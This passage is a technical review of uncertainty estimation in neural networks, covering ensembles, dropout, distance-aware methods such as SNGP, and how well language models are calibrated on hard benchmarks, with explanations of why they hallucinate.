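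Ensembles can still become overconfident far from their training data. In one experiment, researchers trained 30 networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and grouped test images by how far their features were from the nearest training image. Entropy rose with distance, as it should, but accuracy fell faster than confidence.

An ensemble's underconfidence can help on shifted data, as it probably did in the tests of Roschewitz and colleagues, because accuracy can fall somewhat before the ensemble becomes overconfident. But an ensemble can remain too underconfident even on shifted data. In a test on noisy CIFAR-10 images, Rahaman and Thiery's plain ensemble had an ECE of 15.1%, which scaling after averaging reduced to 1.7%. They had trained its members on blends of images, which tends to make networks underconfident even before averaging.

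### Monte Carlo dropout and the cost of separate training

The computing resources a deep ensemble needs grow in proportion to its size, as *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) notes. Five networks need five times as much training, storage and computation per prediction as one, although they can be trained in parallel.

Monte Carlo dropout requires training and storing only one network. Dropout switches off random units during training, and the Monte Carlo version also does so at test time. It runs each input through the network several times with different units switched off, then averages the probabilities. Five passes still take five times as much computation as one.

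Dropout takes less computation than an ensemble, but its predictions disagree less with one another. Fort and colleagues found that the versions of a network produced by dropout made predictions similar to those of the original. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested networks trained on digits with images of letters, entropy rose much more slowly with extra dropout passes than with extra ensemble members, and dropout still classified some letters as digits with almost complete certainty. Dropout can still be a reasonable choice for milder shifts in the data, where it performed fairly close to ensembles in the benchmark of Ovadia and colleagues.

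Averaging dropout passes can also make a network underconfident. When Rahaman and Thiery trained dropout networks on blended CIFAR-100 images, averaging the passes raised expected calibration error from 4.9% to 9.1%.

The vote-share limit applies to dropout too, because switching off a fixed set of units leaves another ReLU network. These networks share most of their weights, so they are more likely to choose the same class far from the data. But sharing weights doesn't always make members alike. *Embedded Ensembles* (2022) studied a form of Monte Carlo dropout and another method with shared weights, and found that the members behaved either almost independently or like small variations of one model, depending on the setup.

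### Ensembles of fine-tuned models

Training a large language model five times from scratch is usually too expensive, so researchers often fine-tune one pretrained model several times with LoRA. For example, *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) trains five LoRA adapters from different random seeds and uses differences between their answers to estimate uncertainty due to missing knowledge. All five start from the same pretrained weights, so they may share mistakes learned in pretraining.

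Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how much disagreement this removes. They trained small language models together for part of the run, then let copies continue separately with the remaining data in different orders. Compared with fully separate training, the share of disagreement lost was approximately

0.857 × (shared fraction of training)^0.445.

Models that share the first tenth of their training disagree about 31% less than separately trained models, and models that share the first half disagree about 63% less. When models shared 62.5% of their training, LoRA copies had a quarter to a half of the disagreement of copies whose weights could all change. By the formula, these LoRA copies would have only about 8% to 15% of the disagreement between separately trained models.

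These figures come from small models continuing the same kind of training, so fine-tuning a large model on a new task could give different results. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues note that other researchers found good diversity and calibration in LoRA ensembles for classification. But those researchers compared the ensembles with other models fine-tuned from a shared starting point, and that comparison cannot show how much disagreement the shared pretraining had already removed.

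When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues rewarded ensemble members for disagreeing during training, disagreement increased, but the individual models became worse, which cancelled most of the benefit.

Large differences between fine-tuned models do not guarantee that an ensemble of them will be well calibrated. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) tested a LoRA ensemble of a model that answers questions about medical X-rays. On images from an unfamiliar source, the members' accuracies ranged from 52% to 92%, and averaging them did not improve calibration over a single model. Temperature scaling reduced a single model's ECE to 3.6%. On images from the familiar source, however, the ensemble was better calibrated than the temperature-scaled model.

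LoRA ensembles can still be useful when full retraining is impractical. *ST-LoRA* (2026) labels regions of farm images with an ensemble whose members come from successive stages of one fine-tuning run. Adding members beyond five barely changed the accuracy of the labeled regions but kept improving calibration. If several pretrained models are available, fine-tuning different ones, as Roschewitz and colleagues did, avoids relying on a single pretraining run.

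## Can a network be built to lose confidence with distance?

If every network in an ensemble extends the same trend far from the data, so does their average. Another approach is to make a single network's confidence depend directly on distance from the training data. In *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) call a model distance-aware if some measure of its uncertainty, such as entropy, rises with that distance.

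Liu and colleagues justify the goal with a worst-case argument. Suppose the training data give no information about an input's label. If a two-class model gives class A a probability of 0.9 and the label is B, its Brier score is 0.81. An even split scores 0.25 whichever label is right, so it has the best worst case. They prove the same for any number of classes. The best overall prediction is then a blend of the network's probabilities and an even split, weighted by how likely the input is to belong to the training domain. The rule is deliberately cautious. A classifier trained on trucks but not on pickup trucks could reasonably favour "truck" over an even split when shown a pickup.

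The argument shows why a network should measure how familiar an input is, but not which distance it should use. The paper's formal definition uses the average squared distance to the training examples. With two equal, tight clusters 10 units apart, this average is 25 halfway between them and 50 at the centre of either one, so the empty midpoint counts as closer to the training data than the cluster centres do. Liu and colleagues' method avoids this problem because its uncertainty depends mainly on nearby examples.

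### Keeping different inputs apart

A distance-aware network needs hidden layers that give different inputs different features, and an output layer whose uncertainty grows as those features get farther from the features of the training examples. Ordinary training doesn't ensure either. The hidden layers can discard any difference that doesn't help to separate the classes, which may leave an unfamiliar input with almost the same features as a familiar one. This loss, called feature collapse, is one cause of feature overlap. In an ordinary output layer, confidence depends on how far the features are from the boundaries between classes, not from the training examples.

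Liu and colleagues' method, SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process), makes one change for each requirement. To keep inputs apart, it limits how much each layer of a residual network can change the distance between them. A residual block outputs x + g(x), its input plus a correction. If the corrections for any two inputs differ by at most α times the distance between the inputs, with α below 1, the block multiplies that distance by a factor between 1 − α and 1 + α. A stack of n such blocks multiplies it by a factor between (1 − α)^n and (1 + α)^n.

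With ten blocks and α = 0.1, the distance between two inputs' features is between 0.35 and 2.6 times the distance between the inputs. With α = 0.5, the range is 0.001 to 58 times, so two different inputs can't have identical features but can have nearly identical ones.

SNGP controls α by limiting the spectral norm of each weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. It estimates this norm at every training step. If the norm exceeds a chosen limit c, SNGP multiplies the matrix by c divided by the norm, which reduces the norm to c.

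The guarantee is weaker in practice. Liu and colleagues found that convolutional layers needed a looser limit to perform well, but the proof gives no useful lower bound once α reaches 1. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) add in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* that the proof requires features with as many dimensions as the input. A network that reduces the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image to several hundred features cannot preserve every distance.

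### An output layer that responds to distance

SNGP also replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and in this one the function's values at two points have a correlation of e^(−d²/2), where d is the distance between the points' feature vectors. The correlation is 0.61 at a distance of 1, 0.14 at 2 and 0.01 at 3, so the training labels have almost no influence far from every training example. There, the logits fade to zero, as they do in a radial basis function network, and the uncertainty returns to the level it had before training.

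An exact Gaussian process needs the correlation between every pair of training examples. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, these correlations form a matrix with 2.5 billion entries, and inverting it takes time proportional to the cube of the number of examples. SNGP uses a standard shortcut called random features. It multiplies the network's features by a fixed matrix of random numbers, adds random offsets and takes the cosine of each result. It uses 1,024 of these cosines, scaled so that multiplying two inputs' cosines pair by pair and adding the products gives approximately their correlation, e^(−d²/2). A linear layer on top of the cosines therefore behaves roughly like a Gaussian process, and the whole network can train in the usual way.

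A cosine never exceeds 1, so the logits cannot grow without limit as an input is scaled up. But the approximation is imperfect far from the training data, where the estimated correlation with a training example should be zero but is typically off by about 0.03. In a one-dimensional test, Liu and colleagues found that the random-feature version closely followed an exact Gaussian process, apart from some periodic ripples.

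SNGP calculates the variance with the Laplace approximation, as in a Bayesian last layer, but uses the cosines as the features. It adds up the training examples' contributions during the last pass through the data. Each logit then has a Gaussian distribution whose variance v is small where there are many training examples and close to 1 far from all of them.

The 2020 version draws ten random sets of logits from this distribution, applies softmax to each and averages the resulting probabilities. The 2022 version divides the logits by √(1 + πv/8) before applying softmax. Both versions pass the input through the network only once.

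A simplified two-class example shows the effect. Suppose 1,000 training examples have identical features, and the network gives each one a probability of 0.88.

| Distance from the examples | Logit gap | Variance | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1.21 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Confidence falls mostly because the logit gap shrinks. The variance matters less, because even at its maximum of 1 it only divides the gap by 1.18. But in an ordinary Bayesian last layer on ReLU features, the gap keeps growing with distance and only the variance limits confidence. The 2022 version of SNGP also fits the overall scale of the variance on held-out familiar data. This scale acts much like a temperature, and Liu and colleagues found that it generally made little difference to how well the model detected unfamiliar inputs.

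### What SNGP improves and what it costs

The 2022 paper tested SNGP on a 28-layer residual network. It also tested a version with the Gaussian process layer but no spectral normalisation.

| Training set | Method | ECE | ECE on corrupted images | AUROC on house numbers | AUROC on the other CIFAR dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary network | 0.028 | 0.153 | 94.6% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian process layer only | 0.017 | 0.100 | 96.4% | 90.2% |
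| CIFAR-10 | SNGP | 0.017 | 0.099 | 96.0% | 90.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ensemble of ten | 0.011 | 0.092 | 94.7% | 91.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary network | 0.107 | 0.258 | 79.9% | 79.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian process layer only | 0.034 | 0.059 | 83.5% | 79.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | SNGP | 0.030 | 0.060 | 84.6% | 79.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Ensemble of ten | 0.041 | 0.146 | 81.2% | 81.4% |

SNGP greatly improved calibration on corrupted images, and for CIFAR-100 it did much better than the ensemble. It also beat the ensemble at detecting that images of house numbers were unlike the training data. Photographs from the other CIFAR dataset are harder to distinguish from the training data, and on these SNGP barely improved on the ordinary network and did slightly worse than the ensemble.

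Spectral normalisation made almost no difference in these tests, although in theory it is one of the two parts of the solution. It had seemed essential in the 2020 paper, where ECE on corrupted CIFAR-10 images was 0.175 with the Gaussian process layer alone and 0.090 with full SNGP. Part of this change may be because later work fitted the variance scale, which could correct the calibration with or without spectral normalisation.

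The evidence for spectral normalisation is stronger on text. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained transformer, to sort requests to a chatbot into 150 known types, then tested it on requests that fit none of them. The AUROC for detecting those requests was 89.7% for the ordinary model, 94.1% with the Gaussian process layer alone and 96.9% with full SNGP. An ensemble of ten models reached 96.4%. These results don't confirm the theory behind the method, because limiting a transformer's weight matrices doesn't by itself keep α below 1. Its attention layers mix parts of the input in a way that depends on the input itself.

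On the larger ImageNet dataset, SNGP reduced ECE on corrupted images from 0.103 to 0.045, about the same as an ensemble's 0.047. The ensemble was more accurate on ordinary images, however (77.9% against 76.1%). Detection remained poor on DNA sequences, where AUROC rose only from 64.0% to 67.2% for a network trained on ten classes of bacteria and tested on 60 others.

SNGP needs much less computation than an ensemble. In the 2020 tests, a prediction on a CIFAR-10 image took 3.9 milliseconds with the ordinary network, 6.3 with SNGP and 38.1 with the ensemble of ten. For BERT, the times were 10.4, 17.4 and 84.5 milliseconds.

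Combining the methods can also help. An ensemble of ten SNGP networks had an ECE of 0.042 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, less than half that of either a single SNGP network or an ordinary ensemble. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, the combination was no better calibrated than a single SNGP network. Data augmentation, which trains a network on altered copies of its examples, can improve calibration as much as a new output layer. An otherwise ordinary network trained with an augmentation method called AugMix had an ECE of 0.035 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, well below SNGP's 0.099. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, however, AugMix had an ECE of 0.131 and SNGP had 0.060. AugMix teaches the network which changes to an image it should ignore, so it should help most when new images resemble the altered copies.

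### Class centres and feature densities

Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification (DUQ), which van Amersfoort and others proposed in 2020, learns a centre for each class in feature space. Each class's score is a bell-shaped function of the distance between the input's features and that class's centre, so all the scores fall towards zero when the features are far from every centre. To prevent feature collapse, it penalises the network when small changes to the input change the output too much or too little.

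This penalty takes extra computation because training must differentiate the network's gradients. Liu and colleagues also argue that it suits residual networks poorly, since it can push the corrections g(x) towards zero and leave blocks that only copy their inputs. In their tests, DUQ had an ECE of 0.183 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, worse than the ordinary network's 0.153. DUQ can also be hard to train with many classes. In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) could not get it to converge on CIFAR-100, which they attributed to noisy estimates of the 100 centres.

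Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), by Mukhoti and others, uses spectral normalisation but keeps the ordinary softmax layer. After training, it fits a Gaussian distribution to each class's features and uses these distributions to compute the density at a new input's features. A low density signals an unfamiliar input. Unlike SNGP and DUQ, DDU leaves the network's softmax confidence unchanged. A scaled-up input can therefore have a density near zero and a confidence near 1, so a system that uses DDU must check both.

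### Two routes to a proof

An exact Gaussian process layer approaches equal probabilities for all classes as an input's features move far from those of every training example. In practice, SNGP does not guarantee that an input far from the training data will have such distant features, and its random-feature layer only approximates the exact layer's behavior. Two other methods have proofs about how they behave on inputs far from the data.

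Meinke and Hein's method, CCU (2020), applies the blend of network probabilities and an even split directly. Alongside the classifier, it uses two density models, one for familiar inputs and one for unfamiliar ones. Let r be the density of familiar inputs at a given point divided by the density of unfamiliar ones, after weighting each by how common that kind of input is. With ten classes, the final confidence is at most

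(r + 0.1) / (r + 1),

even if the classifier itself is certain. This limit is 0.99 when r is 100, 0.55 when r is 1 and 0.11 when r is 0.01.

The densities are mixtures of bell-shaped clusters. If the clusters for unfamiliar inputs are wider than those for familiar ones, r shrinks towards zero with distance from the familiar clusters in every direction, and the predicted probabilities approach an even split across the classes. Within a ball of a given radius, an input's distance to each cluster centre can vary only by a known amount, which puts a ceiling on r and therefore on confidence everywhere in the ball. This can protect against someone searching the ball for an input that raises confidence. The ceiling is useful only where r is small, so an unfamiliar photograph that is close to familiar ones under the density models gets no real protection.

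Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, object that modelling the distribution of the data is harder than classifying them. They instead add an extra class for unfamiliar inputs. Its logit is a constant plus the sum of the squared features, each multiplied by a positive weight. The other classes' logits are affine in the features, so the extra class's logit eventually outgrows them as the features grow. An ordinary extra class would offer no such guarantee, because its logit would also be affine and another class's logit could outgrow it.

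In any network with this extra class, the confidence in an original class provably cannot tend to 1 as an input is scaled up. For ReLU networks, under the condition in Hein and colleagues' theorem, the extra class's probability provably tends to 1 as almost any input is scaled up, so the original classes' probabilities tend to zero.

The proof does not give the distance at which this happens. Suppose a network has one feature, s, and its logits are 2s for class A, 0 for class B, and 0.1s² − 4 for the extra class.

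| Feature value | Probability of class A | Probability of the extra class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 1.0000 | 0.0000 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 22 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 25 | 0.0002 | 0.9998 |

The network gives class A almost all the probability at s = 10, and its prediction changes only near s = 22. The guarantee holds for this network, but it does not prevent overconfidence in between.

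Ordinary unfamiliar images can have weak features, and the extra class's logit is lowest when all the features are zero. Such an image therefore gets a lower extra logit than a familiar image with strong features. The proof doesn't cover this case because it relies on features growing. Rashid and colleagues deal with more realistic inputs by training the extra class on an additional set of unfamiliar images. How well this works depends on how closely those images resemble the ones the network later receives. The guarantee for the infinite-feature extension of a Bayesian last layer similarly didn't cover ordinary images.

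### Training on unfamiliar inputs

Researchers can also train a network to be unsure about examples they know to be unfamiliar. Hein and colleagues did this with adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), in which half of each training batch is noise. For each noise image, the method takes 40 small steps to find nearby pixel values that raise the network's confidence, then trains the network to be less confident there. On CIFAR-10, this lowered average confidence on noise from 0.83 to 0.10. However, it does not stop a ReLU network from approaching certainty as an input is scaled up.

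Noise is very different from most inputs that a classifier receives by accident. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples Against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (Tang, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes OTIS, a method for generating training inputs that look more like ambiguous photographs. OTIS turns the training images into short codes with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them. It then solves an optimal transport problem, finding the most efficient way to move a smooth cloud of random points onto these codes. The solution divides the cloud into cells, and all the points in a cell go to the same code. OTIS selects the boundaries between cells whose codes point in the most different directions. It blends the codes on either side, turns the blends back into images and trains the classifier to give every class equal probability on these images.

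Tang and colleagues compared OTIS with their own reruns of earlier methods. The table gives each CIFAR-10 network's test error, then its average confidence on each kind of image. The last column shows confidence on noise that was adjusted to raise it. The CCU version here uses no additional image dataset.

| Method | Test error | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Uniform noise | Adjusted noise |
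|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 5.8% | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| ACET | 6.9% | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| CCU | 5.9% | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| OTIS | 7.5% | 0.95 | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

CCU and ACET spread confidence evenly across the classes on both kinds of noise, but their confidence stayed high on real photographs. OTIS did far better on house numbers, but its improvement on CIFAR-100 was smaller and it made more mistakes on familiar images. It also has no proof covering distant inputs.

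These reruns did not match the original ACET results. Tang and colleagues' ACET network still had an average confidence of 0.65 on another kind of noise, whereas the original network's confidence on noise fell to 0.10. The networks and the noise may have differed, but the gap suggests that the benefits of this training depend heavily on the details.

OTIS was less successful with more classes. On a network trained on CIFAR-100, it raised average confidence on CIFAR-10 photographs from 0.56 to 0.62 and test error from 23.0% to 27.7%. Confidence on familiar images hardly changed while accuracy fell, so overconfidence on those images rose from 0.06 to 0.12. CCU did even worse, with an error of 50.7%.

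### Does distance reveal mistakes?

A network that detects unfamiliar inputs may still be poor at detecting its own errors. Postels and colleagues tested this under gradual shifts. They use "calibration" to mean how well uncertainty ranks wrong answers above right ones, which is not what ECE measures. The table gives the AUROC for this ranking. In the last two tests, the networks label every pixel of a street scene. The simulated driving test starts at midday and gradually adds darkness or rain.

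| Method | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted CIFAR-100 | Corrupted street photographs | Simulated driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 78.2% | 76.2% | 81.5% | 85.4% |
| SNGP | 83.3% | 78.8% | 83.3% | 85.3% |
| DUQ | 77.3% | failed to train | failed to train | failed to train |
| DDU | 67.3% | 63.5% | 73.1% | 46.7% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 86.6% | 81.8% | 84.6% | 84.3% |
| Ensemble | 85.0% | 82.4% | 83.5% | 86.3% |

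DDU was much worse than ordinary softmax entropy, and slightly worse than guessing in the driving test. Postels and colleagues explain that a density over features ignores the network's prediction. A smudged digit halfway between a "1" and a "7" can have very familiar features and still get the wrong label. This is a good reason not to use density alone to predict mistakes, but it isn't evidence against using DDU to detect unfamiliar inputs.

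SNGP performed best among the distance-based methods in this table. Postels and colleagues write that it consistently beat softmax entropy, though it was marginally behind in the driving test. They also say that its inventors measured calibration only on in-distribution data, but the 2020 paper reports ECE on corrupted images. The two sets of results are compatible because SNGP can bring confidence much closer to accuracy on corrupted images while only slightly improving its ranking of answers.

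### Distance and meaning

Postels and colleagues also varied how strongly each method preserved distances. For SNGP, DUQ and DDU, stronger preservation did not reliably give better uncertainty estimates. They suspect this is because straight-line distance between pixel values has little meaning for images. Moving a photograph of a dog a few pixels to the left can change thousands of values without changing what it shows. In text, adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning.

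Liu and colleagues reply that preserving surface distance still gives some protection for distance in meaning, as long as the ratio between the two is finite. However, the protection can be very weak. In the ten-block network, features stay at least 0.35 times as far apart as the inputs. If two sentences are 1 unit apart on the surface and 20 units apart in meaning, their features need be only 0.35 apart, and the Gaussian process layer treats features that close as nearly identical. Conversely, if moving the dog changes the pixels by 20 units, the features must move by at least 7, and the layer would treat the moved dog as completely unfamiliar. A network that preserved pixel distances this strictly would be too cautious about harmless changes, which may be one reason looser limits work better.

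Data augmentation and pretraining can teach a network which differences between inputs matter, and Liu and colleagues recommend combining them with SNGP. The raw distances between a pretrained network's features may still need adjusting. Dividing each feature vector by its length helped Müller and Hein's distance-based detector, and it might also help SNGP, whose Gaussian process layer relies on straight-line distances between features.

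## Are language models overconfident on unfamiliar questions?

Language models often express much more confidence than their accuracy justifies when a question goes beyond what they learned, although recent models differ widely. A model's internal probabilities can be well calibrated while its text sounds certain, so whether it appears overconfident depends on whether researchers measure its probabilities or its wording.

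A language model is a classifier. It divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and its classes are all the tokens that could come next. Pretraining, the first stage of training, minimises cross-entropy on a huge collection of text.

The theorem about scaled-up inputs does not carry over to language models. Tokens come from a fixed list, so they can't be scaled up, and most language models normalise their features before the last layer, which keeps the logits bounded. An unfamiliar question here is one about a rare fact, an invented person or a problem the model can't solve, and its wording can be completely ordinary. For example, "When was the player Wilson Brown born?" reads like a question about a real basketball player, but this player is invented.

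### Three ways to measure confidence

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong.

Token probability is the probability the model gives to the tokens of its answer. A model with no information about a person's birthday could give each of the 365 dates a probability of about 0.3%. That would be perfectly calibrated, but the reader would see only the one date the model outputs. Token probability is also hard to interpret when an answer has many phrasings, because phrasings such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" split the answer's probability between them.

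Measuring confidence by the agreement between sampled answers avoids the problem of phrasing. Researchers ask the model the same question several times and measure its confidence as the share of answers with the same meaning. If the model gives three different birthdays for the same person in three attempts, that suggests it is guessing. But a model can also repeat a mistake. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials, so at least five of its answers agreed on the same wrong number.

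Stated confidence is the percentage a model writes when asked how sure it is. It is the easiest measure for users because it requires only one answer and no access to the model's probabilities. However, the model generates this percentage as it does any other text, so the figure need not match the token probabilities or the agreement between samples.

### Early evidence on pretrained models

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) tested models of 800 million to 52 billion weights from the AI company Anthropic. The largest models' token probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, across a wide range of subjects. Calibration generally improved with model size. One likely reason for the good calibration is that the same words continue in many different ways in the training text, so complete certainty would raise the loss.

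Calibration got worse when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above". Even the largest model chose that option too rarely. It was better at comparing specific answers than at detecting when all of them were wrong.

For questions without answer options, Kadavath and colleagues had the model write an answer and then asked it whether that answer was true. The probability it gave the token "true" was poorly calibrated unless the prompt included worked examples. With examples, answers the model rated above 50% were much more likely to be right than its answers in general. Showing the model five of its own attempts first also helped, mainly on questions with short answers.

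They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. For each question they collected 30 answers and used the share that were correct as the target. The table shows how well the largest model did this after training only on trivia and after training on the first four tasks together. School maths problems were new to it in both cases.

| Task | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier score, trivia only | Brier score, four tasks |
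|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 86.4% | 87.3% | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 92.8% | 98.7% | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Last word of a passage | 60.6% | 85.3% | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Writing Python functions | 68.7% | 88.1% | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| School maths problems | 62.4% | 75.2% | 0.200 | 0.121 |

On new tasks, the model could sometimes still rank questions by how likely it was to answer them correctly, even when its probabilities were inaccurate. After training on trivia, it separated arithmetic questions it could answer from those it couldn't almost as well as when it was trained on arithmetic, but its Brier score was more than four times as high (lower is better). When the task was to predict the last word of a passage, its score was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 it would have earned by always giving itself a 50% chance of being right.

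These errors were mostly underconfidence. Training on more tasks then made the model overconfident on school maths, so it was not consistently underconfident or overconfident on unfamiliar tasks.

A model could do well on this test by learning which questions are hard in general, without learning anything about itself. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of about equal ability with different pretraining data. Each was slightly better at predicting its own successes than the other's.

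### What post-training changes

Post-training turns a pretrained model, which continues text, into an assistant. It often includes reinforcement learning, which makes highly rated answers more likely. In OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report, the model's token probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and clearly less so afterwards.

Suppose, for example, that the evidence gives answer A a 70% chance of being right and answer B a 30% chance. As with contradictory labels, average cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.7. But a model that picks A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time is right in 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of cases, while one that always picks A is right in 70%. Training that rewards only correct answers therefore pushes the probability of A towards 1, even though the evidence for A is no stronger.

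Kadavath and colleagues found this pattern in models that had been through reinforcement learning from human ratings. The models looked badly calibrated, but a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected them on three sets of questions. At that temperature, a probability of 0.99 between two options becomes 0.86. Since the same temperature worked on all three sets, the training seems to have mainly exaggerated the differences between probabilities. The researchers warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause miscalibration that changing the temperature cannot correct. Temperature scaling corrects only token probabilities, not the percentages that a model writes.

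### How overconfident are recent models?

Many recent tests use stated confidence. One is Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 very hard questions written by subject experts. Its calibration error resembles ECE but squares the gaps before averaging them and then takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. At its launch in early 2025, models were right less than 10% of the time and had calibration errors above 80%. By August 2025, calibration errors ranged from 34% to 89%.

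Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists Scale AI's figures for February 2026. The table's last column, 100% minus accuracy, is the error each model would have had if it had always stated 100% confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46% | 66% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49% | 68% |
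| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% | 76% |

Gemini's error was almost as large as it would have been if Gemini had claimed certainty every time. It was lower than the errors at launch mainly because Gemini answered more questions correctly. The errors of Claude and GPT-5 Pro were about 20 points lower than if they had always claimed certainty, which suggests that these models stated lower confidence on many questions.

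This test probably exaggerates overconfidence, because it includes only questions that several leading models had failed. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is 80% confident on 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. On a test made of those 200 questions, its confidence is still 80% but its accuracy is zero. The effect should be weaker for newer models that weren't used to select the questions, though they may make some of the same mistakes.

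Some of the official answers were also wrong. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected faulty questions and answers, which raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 40.4% to 48.2% and lowered its calibration error from 56% to 49%. On the corrected questions alone, the error fell from 74% to 45%. Even after the corrections, the error on the full test was close to the 52% the model would have had if it had always claimed 100% confidence.

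*MSQA* (2026) also found large calibration errors when it tested models on factual questions about different cultures in several languages. When models stated more than 90% confidence, most were right only 20% to 50% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) was 34% for GPT-5.2, 39% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 59% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 68% for Qwen3-Next. *MSQA* describes GPT-5.2 as reasonably calibrated, which is true only in comparison with the other models.

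Newer models vary in how overconfident they are. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models that answer questions by working through source material. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated under normal conditions but mildly overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried.

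Confidence can be much further off on problems at the edge of a model's ability. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) had a leading model estimate its chance of settling each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its average estimate was 62%, but it settled only nine (10%). Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by predicting 50% every time. The estimates still partly separated the conjectures it settled from those it didn't, with an AUROC of 71.4%. The model settled 3 of the 61 conjectures it rated below 70% and 6 of the 26 it rated higher.

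Models can also be underconfident. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) included questions that nobody could be expected to answer. Models tended to state 25% confidence on these, which counts as "I don't know" on this test, but they were right far more often than that. Over the whole test, the two best models had about the same Brier score as the one person who took it. Models were most overconfident on questions about spatial relations and looking up words. They may therefore be more cautious when a question is obviously unanswerable than when it looks routine but is too hard for them.

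### Answering or abstaining

A model can also express uncertainty by declining to answer. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a factual recall test from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, scores this separately through a hallucination rate. This rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not correct, including partial answers and refusals. The test's overall score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

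The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported in 2025 that only four of the first 40 models tested scored above zero. Gemini 3 Pro led with 13. According to *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns from Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks*, it got 54% of questions right and had a hallucination rate of 88%, meaning that it gave wrong answers to 88% of the remaining questions. Those wrong answers made up about 40% of all questions, and it left only about 6% without a full answer.

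By November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with a score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. These figures imply that it answered about 59% of questions correctly and about 5% incorrectly. The newer version of the test leaves out questions that had become too easy, so the real improvement is probably larger than the rise in scores.

A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much, since a model that never answers has a rate of zero. On the earlier version of the test, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis lists is 1%, for the very small model MiniCPM5-1B.

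### Why rare facts lead to false answers

Kalai and colleagues argue that some false statements are a statistical consequence of pretraining, even if the training text contains no errors. Their proof treats a language model as a classifier of true and false statements. Let V be the number of valid statements and E the much larger number of plausible false ones. The classifier labels a statement true if the language model gives it a probability above 1/E. Half of its test set consists of true statements from the same source as the training text, and half consists of random false statements. They prove that

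share of generated statements that are false ≥ 2 × classifier's error rate − V/E − δ.

Here δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and their total probability in the training source. If δ is not zero, scaling the model's probabilities for these statements up or down together would lower the cross-entropy, so training pushes δ towards zero.

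The proof works because each of the classifier's mistakes corresponds to some false text. If it labels a tenth of the false statements true, each of them has a probability above 1/E, so the model generates them more than a tenth of the time. The classifier may also label some true statements false because their probabilities are below the threshold. If δ is small, the model gives the statements below the threshold about the same total probability as the training source does. The true statements among them have a combined probability of at most V/E, which is small, so the rest of the total goes to false ones.

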